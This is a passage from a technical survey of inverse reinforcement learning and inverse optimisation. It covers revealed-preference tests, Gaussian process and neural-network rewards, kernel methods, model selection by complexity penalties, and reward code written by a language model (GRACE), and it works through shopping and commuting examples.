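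A second shopper faces the same prices. He buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears on the first trip, then 4 of apples and 2 of pears on the second, again for €10 each time. But at either trip's prices, the other basket would have cost only €8. The inequalities become

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ's can satisfy, so no utility that increases with the amount of fruit explains both trips. Perhaps his tastes changed between them, or he judges fruit by its price.

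For the first shopper, the numbers also provide a utility function. Each trip gives one tangent, and the utility of any basket is the height of the lowest tangent there:

U(x) = min over k of [u_k + λ_k p_k·(x − x_k)]

With a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears, this is the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b. On the first trip, she could not buy a basket with a + 2b above 10 with her €10, so no affordable basket had a utility above 10. The basket she bought had a utility of exactly 10. The same argument works for the second trip.

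Many other functions fit just as well. Raising u₂ from 10 to 13 still satisfies the inequalities, and the function becomes the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 3. Under this function, she prefers the second basket to the first instead of being indifferent. The smooth function a^0.37 + b^0.37 also fits, apart from rounding in the exponent.

These functions can make different predictions. Suppose both fruits cost €1 a kilo on a third trip and she has €8 to spend. The first function and the smooth one predict that she will buy 4 kilos of each, while the one with u₂ = 13 predicts 2.5 kilos of apples and 5.5 of pears. Other permitted values of u₂ give any amount of apples between 2 and 6 kilos. The two earlier trips rule out only amounts outside this range. For example, if she bought 1 kilo of apples and 7 of pears, she would be choosing them over the basket from her second trip, which would also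 cost €8. But on the second trip she paid €10 for that basket when 1 kilo of apples and 7 of pears would have cost €9.

Afriat's theorem also shows that if any utility function that always favours more of a good explains the trips, then a concave one does too. A finite record of purchases therefore can't rule out diminishing returns, as long as the price of each good doesn't depend on how much the shopper buys. If prices also stay the same from trip to trip and only her income changes, any purchases that use up her money will pass the test, so the record can't rule out that she is maximising some utility function.

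Even unlimited data would not determine the scale of the utility, since U³ ranks baskets of fruit exactly as U does. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, note that for optimising agents in general, two objectives related by an increasing transformation have the same best decisions. An observer can therefore at most learn which decisions are best in each situation.

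### Gaussian processes

Afriat's test is exact, so a shopper can fail it by making a single mistake. It also applies only to separate purchases, not to sequences in which each action affects the next. The Gaussian process method that Levine and colleagues published in 2011 allows for both mistakes and sequences. The Gaussian process is the *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each reward function is before the learner sees any behaviour.

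The prior depends on a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the rewards of two states should agree. If x and x′ are the lists of features of two states, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ Λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²)

where β sets the overall size of the rewards and Λ_i is the relevance of feature i. Take two states that differ by one unit in a single feature. If that feature's relevance is 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61. If it is 0.01, the correlation is 0.995, so the rewards are almost certain to be nearly equal and the feature hardly matters. The method learns the relevances from the demonstrations, along with the reward.

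It would be expensive to learn a separate reward for every state. The learner instead picks a limited number of *inducing points*, which are places in the space of features, and learns a list u of the rewards there. Levine and colleagues used the features of the states that the demonstrator visited, plus some random states. The rewards everywhere else follow from

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

where K_uu contains the kernel's values between inducing points and K_ru those between all states and the inducing points. With a single inducing point that has a reward of 1, and a relevance of 1, the reward is 0.61 one unit away, 0.14 two units away and 0.01 three units away. Far from every inducing point it returns to zero, the average of the prior.

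The method assumes that the demonstrations come from an entropy-maximising agent, which takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Q(s,a) is the total value the agent can expect after taking a, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions. Such an agent is nearly deterministic when one action is much better than the others and nearly random when its options are about equally good. The product of these probabilities over all the demonstrated steps is P(D | r), the probability of the demonstrations D under the reward r.

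The learner then searches for the rewards u and the kernel settings θ (that is, β and the relevances) that maximise

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(θ)

The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises rewards that don't fit the kernel. Suppose two inducing points have a correlation of 0.95 and β is 1. The penalty is about 0.5 if both have a reward of 1, but 20 if one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. The second pair is therefore about 300 million times less probable under the prior, so the demonstrations would have to provide very strong evidence for it. The third term, which Levine and colleagues label a penalty for complexity on their poster, favours kernels under which the rewards vary in few ways.

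Without a safeguard, the third term would bring back Ng and Russell's problem that a reward of zero explains everything. The term grows without limit as β or the relevances shrink towards zero, and if the rewards shrink too, nothing in the first two terms stops it. The optimiser would then return a reward of zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this by treating the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy and by including the last term, which penalises kernels that make the rewards at two inducing points almost perfectly correlated. The last term also encourages low relevances for features that don't help.

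The search can still get stuck at a local optimum, so they restart it from random positions. Restarting matters most with their second kernel, which is designed for rewards with sudden jumps, such as a commuter's penalty for arriving after nine. The ordinary kernel represents these rewards poorly because it makes similar rewards likely for similar features everywhere. The second kernel stretches each feature around a learned point and compresses it elsewhere, so the reward can change quickly near that point and slowly further away.

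### The 2011 experiments

The first test used grids of 32 × 32 squares with coloured objects scattered over them. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or stay still, with a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. Within three squares of an object of colour 1, the reward was positive if an object of colour 2 was also within two squares, and negative otherwise. The reward was zero everywhere else, and other colours did not affect it.

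No weighted sum of the two conditions can express this reward. Being near colour 1 alone is worth −1 and being near colour 2 alone is worth 0, so a weighted sum would value being near both at −1, but the true value is positive. Levine and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL, which uses a weighted sum, and with FIRL, their earlier method, which builds nonlinear features but assumes an optimal demonstrator. Each method learned from between 4 and 128 paths of eight steps each. With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian process learned rewards whose best policies did as well as those for the true reward, including on four new grids where the objects had moved. It also worked with up to 12 colours. FIRL did worse, probably because it found a complicated reward that made even the demonstrator's mistakes optimal.

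In the second test, a car on a three-lane motorway had to go as fast as possible, but within two car lengths of a police vehicle it could go no faster than twice the speed of traffic. With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the other methods on the roads it had learned from, but much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the old roads but depended on the wrong features, and their performance there would not have revealed this. Levine and colleagues also collected demonstrations from people and got similar results.

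These tests favour the method in two ways. The computer-generated demonstrations came from exactly the behavioural model that the learner assumed, and the human drivers were carrying out a task with a known objective, not acting on their own preferences. Levine and colleagues also say they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when the reward is a weighted sum of features that are already known.

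### Neural-network rewards

A Gaussian process needs informative features, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. In 2015 Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced it with a neural network and kept the maximum entropy model of behaviour. Training compares how often the demonstrator visited each state with how often an agent would visit it under the current reward. If the demonstrator visited a state more often than the agent would, the learner adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward for that state and for others that the network represents similarly. The network can learn its own features from raw inputs, such as a map.

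Their method still had to solve the whole decision problem after each adjustment, which requires a known model of the environment. In 2016, Finn, Levine and Abbeel removed this requirement by estimating the comparison from sampled behaviour. They used their method to train robots to place dishes and pour from one cup into another.

More flexible rewards also increased the ambiguity described in the previous section. A network that takes the current state, the action and the next state as inputs can represent potential shaping, so it may learn a reward like R′ in the corridor. In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine tried to separate the reward from the shaping by training a network for each. They proved that this recovers the true reward up to a constant, but only under conditions that include deterministic transitions and a reward that depends on the state alone.

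A network's prior is also harder to examine than a kernel's. It depends on the architecture, the training procedure and when training stops, and nobody can tell from these how quickly the reward may change between two states.

### Learning the gradient of an objective

Operations researchers study similar problems under the name *inverse optimisation*. They observe decisions, assume that each one minimises a cost subject to known constraints, and infer the cost. In a survey of the field, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, distinguish classical methods, which accept only costs that make every observed decision exactly optimal, from data-driven methods, which penalise a cost for the extent to which the decisions fall short. The usual candidates in both are linear functions, quadratic functions, and sums of known convex functions with unknown weights. (A function is convex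 if its negative is concave, so minimising a convex cost is the same problem as maximising a concave utility.)

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, found a way to do without such a formula. If x* minimises a cost over a convex set of allowed decisions, then

f(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed decision x

where f is the *gradient* of the cost, the list of its slopes in each direction. In other words, no small allowed move away from x* reduces the cost. This condition, a *variational inequality*, involves only the gradient, so a learner can model f directly and never write down the cost.

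Bertsimas and colleagues look for f in a space of functions built from a kernel. Each function has a size, or *norm*, which is larger the more sharply the function varies. The learner picks the function with the smallest norm among those that nearly satisfy the inequality at all the observed decisions. It must also exclude f = 0, which satisfies every such inequality. The space has infinitely many dimensions, but the best function is always a combination of kernels centred on the data, so a computer can find it by solving a convex quadratic program whose size grows in proportion to the number of observations.

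They designed this method mainly for equilibria, such as the prices that competing firms set or the traffic on a road network. In that setting, f need not be the gradient of any single objective. For a single agent, f should be the gradient of one objective, but an unrestricted kernel method does not guarantee this.

Suppose a shopper can buy up to 5 kilos of apples. She buys 1 kilo when the price is €2 per kilo and 2 kilos when it is €3. A learner could explain both choices by inferring that her marginal value for apples is 1 + x euros per kilo when she has x kilos. This equals the price at both choices, so the first-order condition holds exactly. But it also means that each additional kilo is worth more to her than the last, and that her total benefit from x kilos is x + x²/2 euros. At a price of €3, buying 2 kilos would then be her worst option, leaving her €2 worse off than buying none.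 Her best option would be to buy 5 kilos, which would leave her €2.50 better off than buying none.

With more than one good, there may be no function with the fitted slopes. Suppose an extra kilo of apples is worth €1 to someone with no pears and €2 to someone with a kilo of pears, while a kilo of pears is always worth €1. Someone with neither would gain €1 by getting a kilo of pears and then €2 by getting a kilo of apples, but would lose only €2 by giving up the pears and then the apples. She would end up €1 better off with the same goods she started with.

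Afriat's inequalities rule out both cases because they compare every pair of choices instead of checking each choice separately. In the apple example, utility is in euros, so λ is 1 and the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2 and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3, which cannot both hold.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead use the *suboptimality loss*, which requires an explicit objective. It is the difference between the cost of the observed decision and the lowest possible cost, both according to the candidate objective. For the 2 kilos of apples, the suboptimality loss is €4.50, while the *first-order loss*, which measures only how far a decision violates the variational inequality, is zero. They prove that the first-order loss is at least as large as the suboptimality loss if the candidate cost is convex, but the cost in this example is not convex.

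To keep the computation manageable, they restrict the candidates to linear functions, convex quadratics and weighted sums of known convex functions, so the learner must again assume a functional form. In one of their simulations, a consumer's utility was a sum of square roots, but the learner could consider only quadratic functions. The learner predicted best when it guarded against the worst case over datasets similar to the one it had, though this could not add the true utility to its candidates.

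### A kernel for the context only

Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, combine a kernel with an objective that is convex by construction. The agent observes a context s, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints, and chooses a decision u, such as the forces to apply to them. The cost is

F(s, u) = uᵀAu + 2g(s)·u

where A is a matrix that makes the first term convex and g can be almost any function in a kernel space. The slopes with respect to u are 2Au + 2g(s), which always belong to a convex function, so neither of the failures in the apple examples can occur. But the cost has to be quadratic in the decision, and only its dependence on the context is free.

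The method did well at imitating an expert controlling simulated walking robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. In the hopper task, it scored 109.9 after learning from 5,000 expert data points, while the expert scored 108.5 and the same method without a kernel scored 31.8. In the walker task, it scored 108.5 and the version without a kernel scored 0.9. In the half-cheetah task, it scored 84.4, below the 105.2 and 107.0 scored by two programs that had learned to copy the expert's actions from a million data points.

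The method can score highly here without learning what the expert was trying to do. In these experiments Long and colleagues fixed A as the identity matrix, so the cost equals ‖u + g(s)‖² minus a term that the decision can't affect. Minimising it means choosing the allowed decision closest to −g(s). The learned objective is therefore a target action for each context, and nothing in it represents walking forward or staying upright. This target is enough for copying the expert in similar situations, but it would not show how to walk with a longer leg.

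The kernel formulation also needs a lot of memory, because the size of the problem grows with the square of the number of data points. Solving it directly with 20,000 points took up to 256 GB. Long and colleagues reduced the memory needed by updating only some of the points at a time, which let them use 100,000 points with the same amount of memory.

### A known decision and an unknown objective

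Even with the right formula, an observer may predict a decision exactly and still learn little about the objective behind it. Suppose a woman has 10 hours a day for two jobs and can spend at most 6 of them on the first. An hour is worth v₁ to her in the first job and v₂ in the second, and she maximises the total value. If v₁ > v₂ > 0, she will spend 6 hours on the first job and 4 on the second, whether an hour in the first is worth 1% more to her than an hour in the second or a hundred times more.

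*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that this is the normal case for linear objectives. If the constraints are linear and the set of allowed decisions is bounded, almost every choice of weights has exactly one best decision, which lies at a corner of that set. The weights that make a given corner optimal form a cone with as many dimensions as there are weights. In the example, the cone contains every pair in which v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ 0. Repeated observations of the same decision can't shrink this cone.

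But they can locate the decision precisely. Ahmadi and colleagues fit one optimal decision to all the observations, and prove that its average distance from the true one is at most 2σ/√K, where σ measures the noise in each of K independent observations. If records of the woman's day are typically off by an hour, a hundred records reduce the average error to at most 12 minutes. Rounding the estimate to a corner then finds the exact decision, and with it the whole cone, with a probability that approaches one as K grows.

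Their method reports the whole cone instead of a single set of weights. Others choose one set from the cone, such as a central one or the one closest to an earlier estimate. Picking the smoothest gradient is a similar choice, because the decisions alone don't determine the gradient.

The observer would learn more if the constraints changed, just as drying the floor revealed more in the corridor. If each hour in the first job also used up an hour of rest, and so took two of her ten hours, she would work only in the first job if v₁ were more than twice v₂ and only in the second if v₁ were less than twice v₂.

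### What smoothness assumes

A Gaussian process or a kernel method replaces the formula with the assumption that situations with similar features have similar rewards or slopes. Someone still has to choose which features to include and how the kernel measures similarity, and these choices affect the results. When Long and colleagues replaced their usual Gaussian kernel with the Laplace kernel, which allows rougher functions, the score fell from 109.9 to 71 in one hopper task and rose from 32 to 52 in one half-cheetah task.

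Assuming only that the reward is smooth lets an observer extrapolate much less far from a few choices than assuming it is a weighted sum. Suppose an observer has seen the commuter arrive at 8:40 and 8:55 but never after nine. With a kernel that treats arrivals half an hour apart as fairly similar, the rewards for 8:55 and 9:05 have a correlation of about 0.95, so the observer will conclude that arriving at 9:05 is nearly as good as arriving at 8:55. With a much narrower kernel, the observer will estimate a reward close to zero for 9:05, because zero is the average of the prior. Both estimates come from the kernel and the prior rather than from evidence about how she feels about being late.

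A Gaussian process also gives a variance, which measures the uncertainty in its estimate. Levine and colleagues used only the average reward, but suggest that a learner could avoid high-variance states or ask for more demonstrations there. This would help with the narrow kernel, but the wide one would give a low variance at 9:05 as well as a wrong reward, because the variance and the reward both depend on the same assumption about similarity.

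Whether this matters depends on how the learner will be used. Bertsimas and colleagues claim only that their fitted model predicts well, not that it reflects reality, and their guarantees cover new data from the same source. But they also suggest using the fitted functions to redesign road networks or the rules of a game, which could create situations unlike any in the data. For that purpose, an observer might prefer to assume only that more is better and that returns diminish, and accept a range such as "between 2 and 6 kilos of apples".

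## Choosing among candidate reward functions

A learner can also start with an explicit collection of candidate reward functions and a rule for choosing one. Choosing whichever candidate fits the data best is a poor rule. If one class of functions contains another, the larger class always fits at least as well, so the learner would always end up with the largest class it had. Most rules therefore penalize complexity.

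### Structural risk minimisation

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) adapts a model selection rule from statistics. The learner has several classes of reward functions, which may use different features, and has to choose both a class and a reward function within it.

The *policy gradient* can measure how well a candidate reward function fits an expert's behaviour. The expert's policy has adjustable parameters, such as the distance at which a driver starts to brake. For a given reward function, the policy gradient is the rate at which the expected total reward changes as each parameter changes. If the driver brakes 30 metres before a junction because that is best for her, a small change in the distance should bring no gain, so the gradient should be zero. If a candidate reward function would give her 2 more units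 of reward for every extra metre, its error is 2.

The learner can estimate the gradient from one recorded trajectory as

Σ_t ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t) × (discounted reward from time t onwards)

where ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action a_t more likely. Testing a new candidate requires no new behaviour, because the learner only has to look up what the candidate pays for the recorded steps. But it does have to know the form of the expert's policy, whose parameters it estimates from the demonstrations.

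A zero gradient is necessary for a candidate reward to be the right one, but it is not sufficient. Every policy has a zero gradient under a reward of zero, and the worst possible policy can have one as well as the best. Qu and colleagues require the feature weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward and the exact opposite of the right reward, unless the list of features contains negated copies. It does not exclude rewards that differ from the right one only by potential shaping.

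Another weakness is that Qu and colleagues average the sizes of the single-trajectory estimates rather than the estimates themselves. Each estimate is noisy, and even for the right reward only the average over many trajectories should be zero. If two trajectories give +1 and −1, their average is 0 but their average size is 1. A reward can therefore score well because it makes the estimates less noisy, without explaining the behaviour any better.

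The price of complexity comes from the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take M data points z₁, z₂ and so on, and toss a coin for each to give it a label σ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class that agrees best with the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over all possible tosses:

E_σ [ max over f of (1/M) Σ σ_i f(z_i) ]

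The complexity is zero if the class contains a single function, because the coin is as likely to disagree with the function as to agree. It is 1 if the class can produce every pattern of +1 and −1. A class that contains only the two constant functions +1 and −1 has a complexity of 0.5 on two data points and about 0.08 on a hundred, because a hundred tosses rarely come out very lopsided.

The learner finds the best reward in each class, adds twice an upper bound R on the class's complexity to its error, and picks the lowest total. Qu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user can set,

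true error of the chosen reward ≤ min over r of [true error of r + 4R(class of r)] + a term that shrinks as 1/√M

where the true error is the average over unlimited demonstrations. The chosen reward is therefore almost as good as the best compromise between fit and complexity that the list offers. Adding more classes costs little. At 95% confidence, going from 5 classes to 50 raises the last term by about 16%. But the theorem does not promise that the learner will pick the right class, or a reward close to the real one, because "error" here means only the size of a gradient.

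### An invented comparison

Suppose an observer has recorded the commuter's choice between the toll road and the free road on 400 mornings, and considers three nested classes of reward function. The smallest contains weighted sums of minutes and euros. The second adds a fixed penalty for arriving after nine, and the largest also adds a separate liking for the toll road on each of the five weekdays. If no feature is larger than 1 and we set the other constants to 1, Qu and colleagues' bound R is the number of features divided by √M. The complexity penalty is then 0.1 per feature. The fitting errors in this table are invented.

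| Class | Features | Fitting error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and euros | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| With lateness | 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| With lateness and weekdays | 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The weekday class fits best, but the lateness class has a lower total. With 10,000 mornings, the penalty would fall to 0.02 per feature. If the fitting errors stayed the same, the totals would be 0.94, 0.41 and 0.36, and the weekday class would have the lowest. Choosing it would then be reasonable, because an improvement due to chance would probably have disappeared with that much data.

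The choice also depends on how tight the bound is. When the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a standard theorem gives a smaller bound of √(2 ln q / M) for q features. With 400 mornings, this makes the totals about 0.50 for the lateness class and 0.40 for the weekday class, which reverses the choice. Both bounds are valid, so the theorem can be used to justify either class.

Qu and colleagues ran simulations on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with quadratic costs. They gave the learner 1,000 trajectories and five nested classes of reward functions, and only the three largest classes contained the real reward. Over 50 experiments, the average error fell until the third class and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising, so the third class had the lowest average sum of error and penalty. In a few experiments, the learner picked one of the two smallest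 classes. Qu and colleagues did not report a test in which no class contained the real reward.

Someone also has to supply the candidate classes of reward functions. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates candidate features automatically as polynomials of the state variables and keeps those whose values are most closely related to the probability of the expert's trajectories. Qu and colleagues object that this approach does not account for complexity.

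### Description length

A learner can also charge for each formula individually. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains a rule for doing this in a review of methods that search for formulas in scientific data. The best formula H is the one that allows the shortest message describing the data D:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(D | H) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the data, so a bad fit makes the message longer. L(H) is the length of the formula. A formula with k symbols, chosen from n different ones, takes k ln n units, plus the length needed to write its parameters to a sensible precision.

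For example, the formula w × minutes + v × euros has seven symbols, of five different kinds if we count every unknown number as the same symbol, so writing it down takes 7 ln 5 = 11.3 units. Adding "+ u × late" makes it eleven symbols of six kinds, which take 19.7 units. The longer formula therefore has to save at least 8.4 units in describing the commuter's choices. If she leaves at 8:10 half the time and at 8:20 the other half, the weighted sum can at best give each choice a probability of one half, which takes ln 2 = 0.69 units a morning. The formula with lateness predicts her choices almost perfectly, so it makes up for its extra length after about 13 mornings, or somewhat more if we include the units needed to write down u.

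In that calculation, "late" was a ready-made symbol. If the observer had to build it by comparing the arrival time with an unknown deadline, the formula would need 13 symbols of seven kinds, and about 21 mornings of data to justify its length. Desmond makes the same point about formulas in general: tan(x) has a shorter description than sin(x)/cos(x) only if tan is on the list of symbols.

He also shows that the rule is effectively equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior that makes longer formulas less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot separate goals from biases does not apply directly here, because the observer has fixed the behavioural model in advance. That model could still be wrong.

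Desmond's examples come from physics, where an accepted answer exists for comparison. With 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times, the rule gave odds of about 1,240 to 1 in favour of a simpler formula over the standard Friedmann equation. He does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong. The two formulas are nearly the same over the range of the data, so the rule ranks the shorter one higher. When he and his colleagues generated artificial data on galaxies from a known law, the rule again ranked other formulas above the true one, most of which behaved differently from it outside the range of the data. The rule would likewise lead an observer who had seen only the commuter's 8:10 departures to choose a formula without the deadline, because that formula is shorter.

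### Building features by combination

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim let the learner build its own candidates. A person supplies a list of simple yes-or-no features, such as "highway" or "hard left turn". The learner joins them with "and" and "not" into composite features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the composites. A composite can include each simple feature, include its negation, or leave it out, so 18 simple features allow about 387 million composites.

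To keep the reward short, the learner uses a prior called the *Indian buffet process*, in which the simple features are customers and the composites are the dishes they choose. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer i takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and also takes α/i new dishes on average. With 18 simple features and α = 1, the expected number of composites is about 3.5, with no upper limit. The learner proposes small random changes to the composites and their weights, and tends to keep those that make the demonstrations more probable under a Boltzmann model.

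Choi and Kim tested this on grids of coloured objects like Levine and colleagues', with a reward of 1 near colours 1 and 2 together, −2 near colour 1 alone and 0 elsewhere. In one example, the learner found four composites:

| Composite feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| near colour 1, not near colour 2, and within nine squares of colour 3 | −7.29 |
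| not within nine squares of colour 3 | 0.51 |

Wherever an object of colour 3 is within nine squares, the two negative weights add up to −18.82, which is 2.2 times the positive weight and close to the right ratio of 2. Elsewhere, the ratio is only 1.2. The structure is largely right, but a reader who took the list literally would conclude that the agent cares about colour 3, which has nothing to do with the real reward. FIRL, Levine and colleagues' older method, needed 21 features. The composites did about as well as Gaussian process rewards when the demonstrator was optimal, and better when a fifth of its actions were random.

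In the taxi experiment, Choi and Kim used 500 real trips by 10 taxis in San Francisco, on a map of 20,531 road segments, and measured how well each method predicted trips it had not learned from.

| Method | Turns predicted | Route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
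| Bayesian IRL, composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The same kind of learner did less than two percentage points better with composite features than with simple ones, so most of the gain over the shortest path did not come from combining features. But the composites made the result easy to interpret. The largest penalty was for hard left turns, and the next largest was for any turn on a highway except the soft right turn that leads to an exit.

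The learner also inferred a strong dislike of roads with a speed limit above 40 mph. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. Their simple features described road type, speed limit, lanes and turns, but not how long a segment took to drive. A driver who only wants to arrive quickly would avoid the highway on short trips and take it on long ones, so the inferred dislike may be a substitute for the missing travel time. The learned reward could therefore predict the wrong road on a twenty-mile trip.

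### When one reward is not enough

The taxi data came from ten drivers, who may not all have wanted the same thing. Choi and Kim's earlier paper, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, allows for an unknown number of rewards. It assumes that each trajectory was produced by a single reward from start to finish, and groups the trajectories with a *Dirichlet-process mixture*. Before the learner looks at a new trajectory, the probability that it belongs to an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the probability that it starts a new group is proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and groups of six and three trajectories, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The learner then takes into account how well each group's reward explains the trajectory.

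In a driving simulation, three artificial drivers had different preferences, and one preferred to hit other cars. Given three short trajectories per driver, the mixture found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average. The policies it inferred fell short of the best by about 0.35, compared with 0.52 for a learner that treated every trajectory separately. Choi and Kim also collected three games of *Mario Bros* from each of four players with different styles. The mixture sorted these games into five groups, because it put one game by the player who collected coins with the expert's games and split the games of the player who liked killing enemies into two groups.

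A mixture model can also infer several agents when there is only one. Suppose an observer groups the commuter's mornings and allows only rewards that are weighted sums of minutes and euros. The 8:10 and 8:20 mornings then form separate groups, each with its own value of time. These two rewards explain the record perfectly, even though it comes from one commuter with one deadline. The observer would predict that she will pay the toll on about half of all mornings, but couldn't tell which ones. A single reward with a feature for lateness would explain the same record, but a mixture model can't add that feature if it isn't on its list.

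### Rewards written by a language model

A program can express any of these rewards, including deadlines and exceptions. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) lists earlier work on rewards with this kind of structure, such as reward machines, which track the stage an agent has reached in a task, and Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes reward code from a task description. Eureka improves the code by testing how well agents trained on it perform the task, so the goal must already be known.

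Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a method they first released in October 2025, start from demonstrations instead. The learner has recordings of an expert and recordings of other behaviour, usually random. It then goes through this loop:

1. A language model reads some of the expert's recordings and writes several Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. It may also pick out the states in which the expert has completed the task, in which case the expert's other states count as negative examples.
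2. The learner scores each function by how well it separates expert states from negative ones.
3. It picks functions at random, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model their code together with states they got wrong. The language model writes corrected versions, and the learner keeps the best of the old and new functions. This repeats for up to 100 generations.
4. If necessary, the learner trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, and starts again.

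The score comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018. It turns the reward r(s) into a probability that a state came from the expert,

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action. If that is 0.5, a reward of 3 gives D = 0.98 and a reward of −3 gives D = 0.09. The score is the average of log D over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over negative states. It includes no penalty for long programs.

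### What GRACE achieved

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three they designed so that the language model could not have seen them. With eight expert trajectories per level, GRACE found functions that gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state. They then trained agents on these functions and compared their success rates with those of agents trained on the real reward and agents trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour. GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per level.

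| Level | Real reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several levels together | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward functions sometimes did better than agents trained on the real reward, because BabyAI gives a reward only for success, while the learned functions also rewarded progress towards the goal. The comparison with GAIL gives GRACE an advantage, because GAIL's network had to interpret pictures of the grid, whereas GRACE's functions received a table listing the type and colour of the object in each square.

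MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls a walking body. In the Ant task, GRACE's best score was 6,085, compared with 6,239 for training on the real reward. GAIL and AIRL, each given 200 expert trajectories, scored 5,521 and 4,308. The results in Hopper were similar, but with smaller gaps. In Walker, GRACE's average of 2,229 was slightly above AIRL's 2,108, but its results varied a lot between runs. In Humanoid, which has many more state variables, GRACE reached 5,921, while both baselines exceeded 6,500. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to a language model for each task.

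For AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, Sapora and colleagues used 28 recordings of people setting a timer or using a stopwatch as positive examples, and about 800 recordings of other apps as negative examples. The reward functions again separated the two sets perfectly. The researchers report a learning curve for agents trained on these functions, averaged over three clock tasks, but don't report a success rate for each task.

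### What readable code adds

A person can check a reward function written as code line by line. The timer function, for example, gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering some of the right digits, and 100 for entering all of them, even if the timer has not started. Someone who wanted a running timer would notice this immediately in the code but would have trouble finding it in a neural network. Code is also reusable. When GRACE learned many BabyAI levels together, it wrote fewer new helper functions after the tenth generation and mostly called existing ones.

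Reading the code carefully still takes work. The Hopper function refers to its inputs only by number. One comment describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the line below it adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty. Across all the lines that use this feature, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the function does the opposite of what the comment describes. The agent still learned to hop. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* describes Eureka's rewards, which are also code, as hard to interpret.

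### How much the language model already knew

Eight demonstrations are very few for choosing among all Python programs, so much of the answer must come from the language model's prior. Desmond describes a similar effect with formulas. Given only three measured numbers about the early universe, his rule picked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). When he replaced the penalty per symbol with probabilities learned from published theories, the rule picked a much more conventional formula from the same data.

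The language model also had hints about the goal. GRACE's reward functions for BabyAI and the phone receive the instruction as an input, and an instruction like "the red ball" largely states the goal, although Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE as needing no description of the task. In BabyAI, they also counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, since the episode ends on success.

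On the phone, the negative examples came from other apps, so a function that only recognised the Clock app would have separated them from the human recordings, unless the language model relabelled the earlier clock screens as negative. The actual function compares the digits on the screen with the requested time, which suggests that the model used knowledge of timers.

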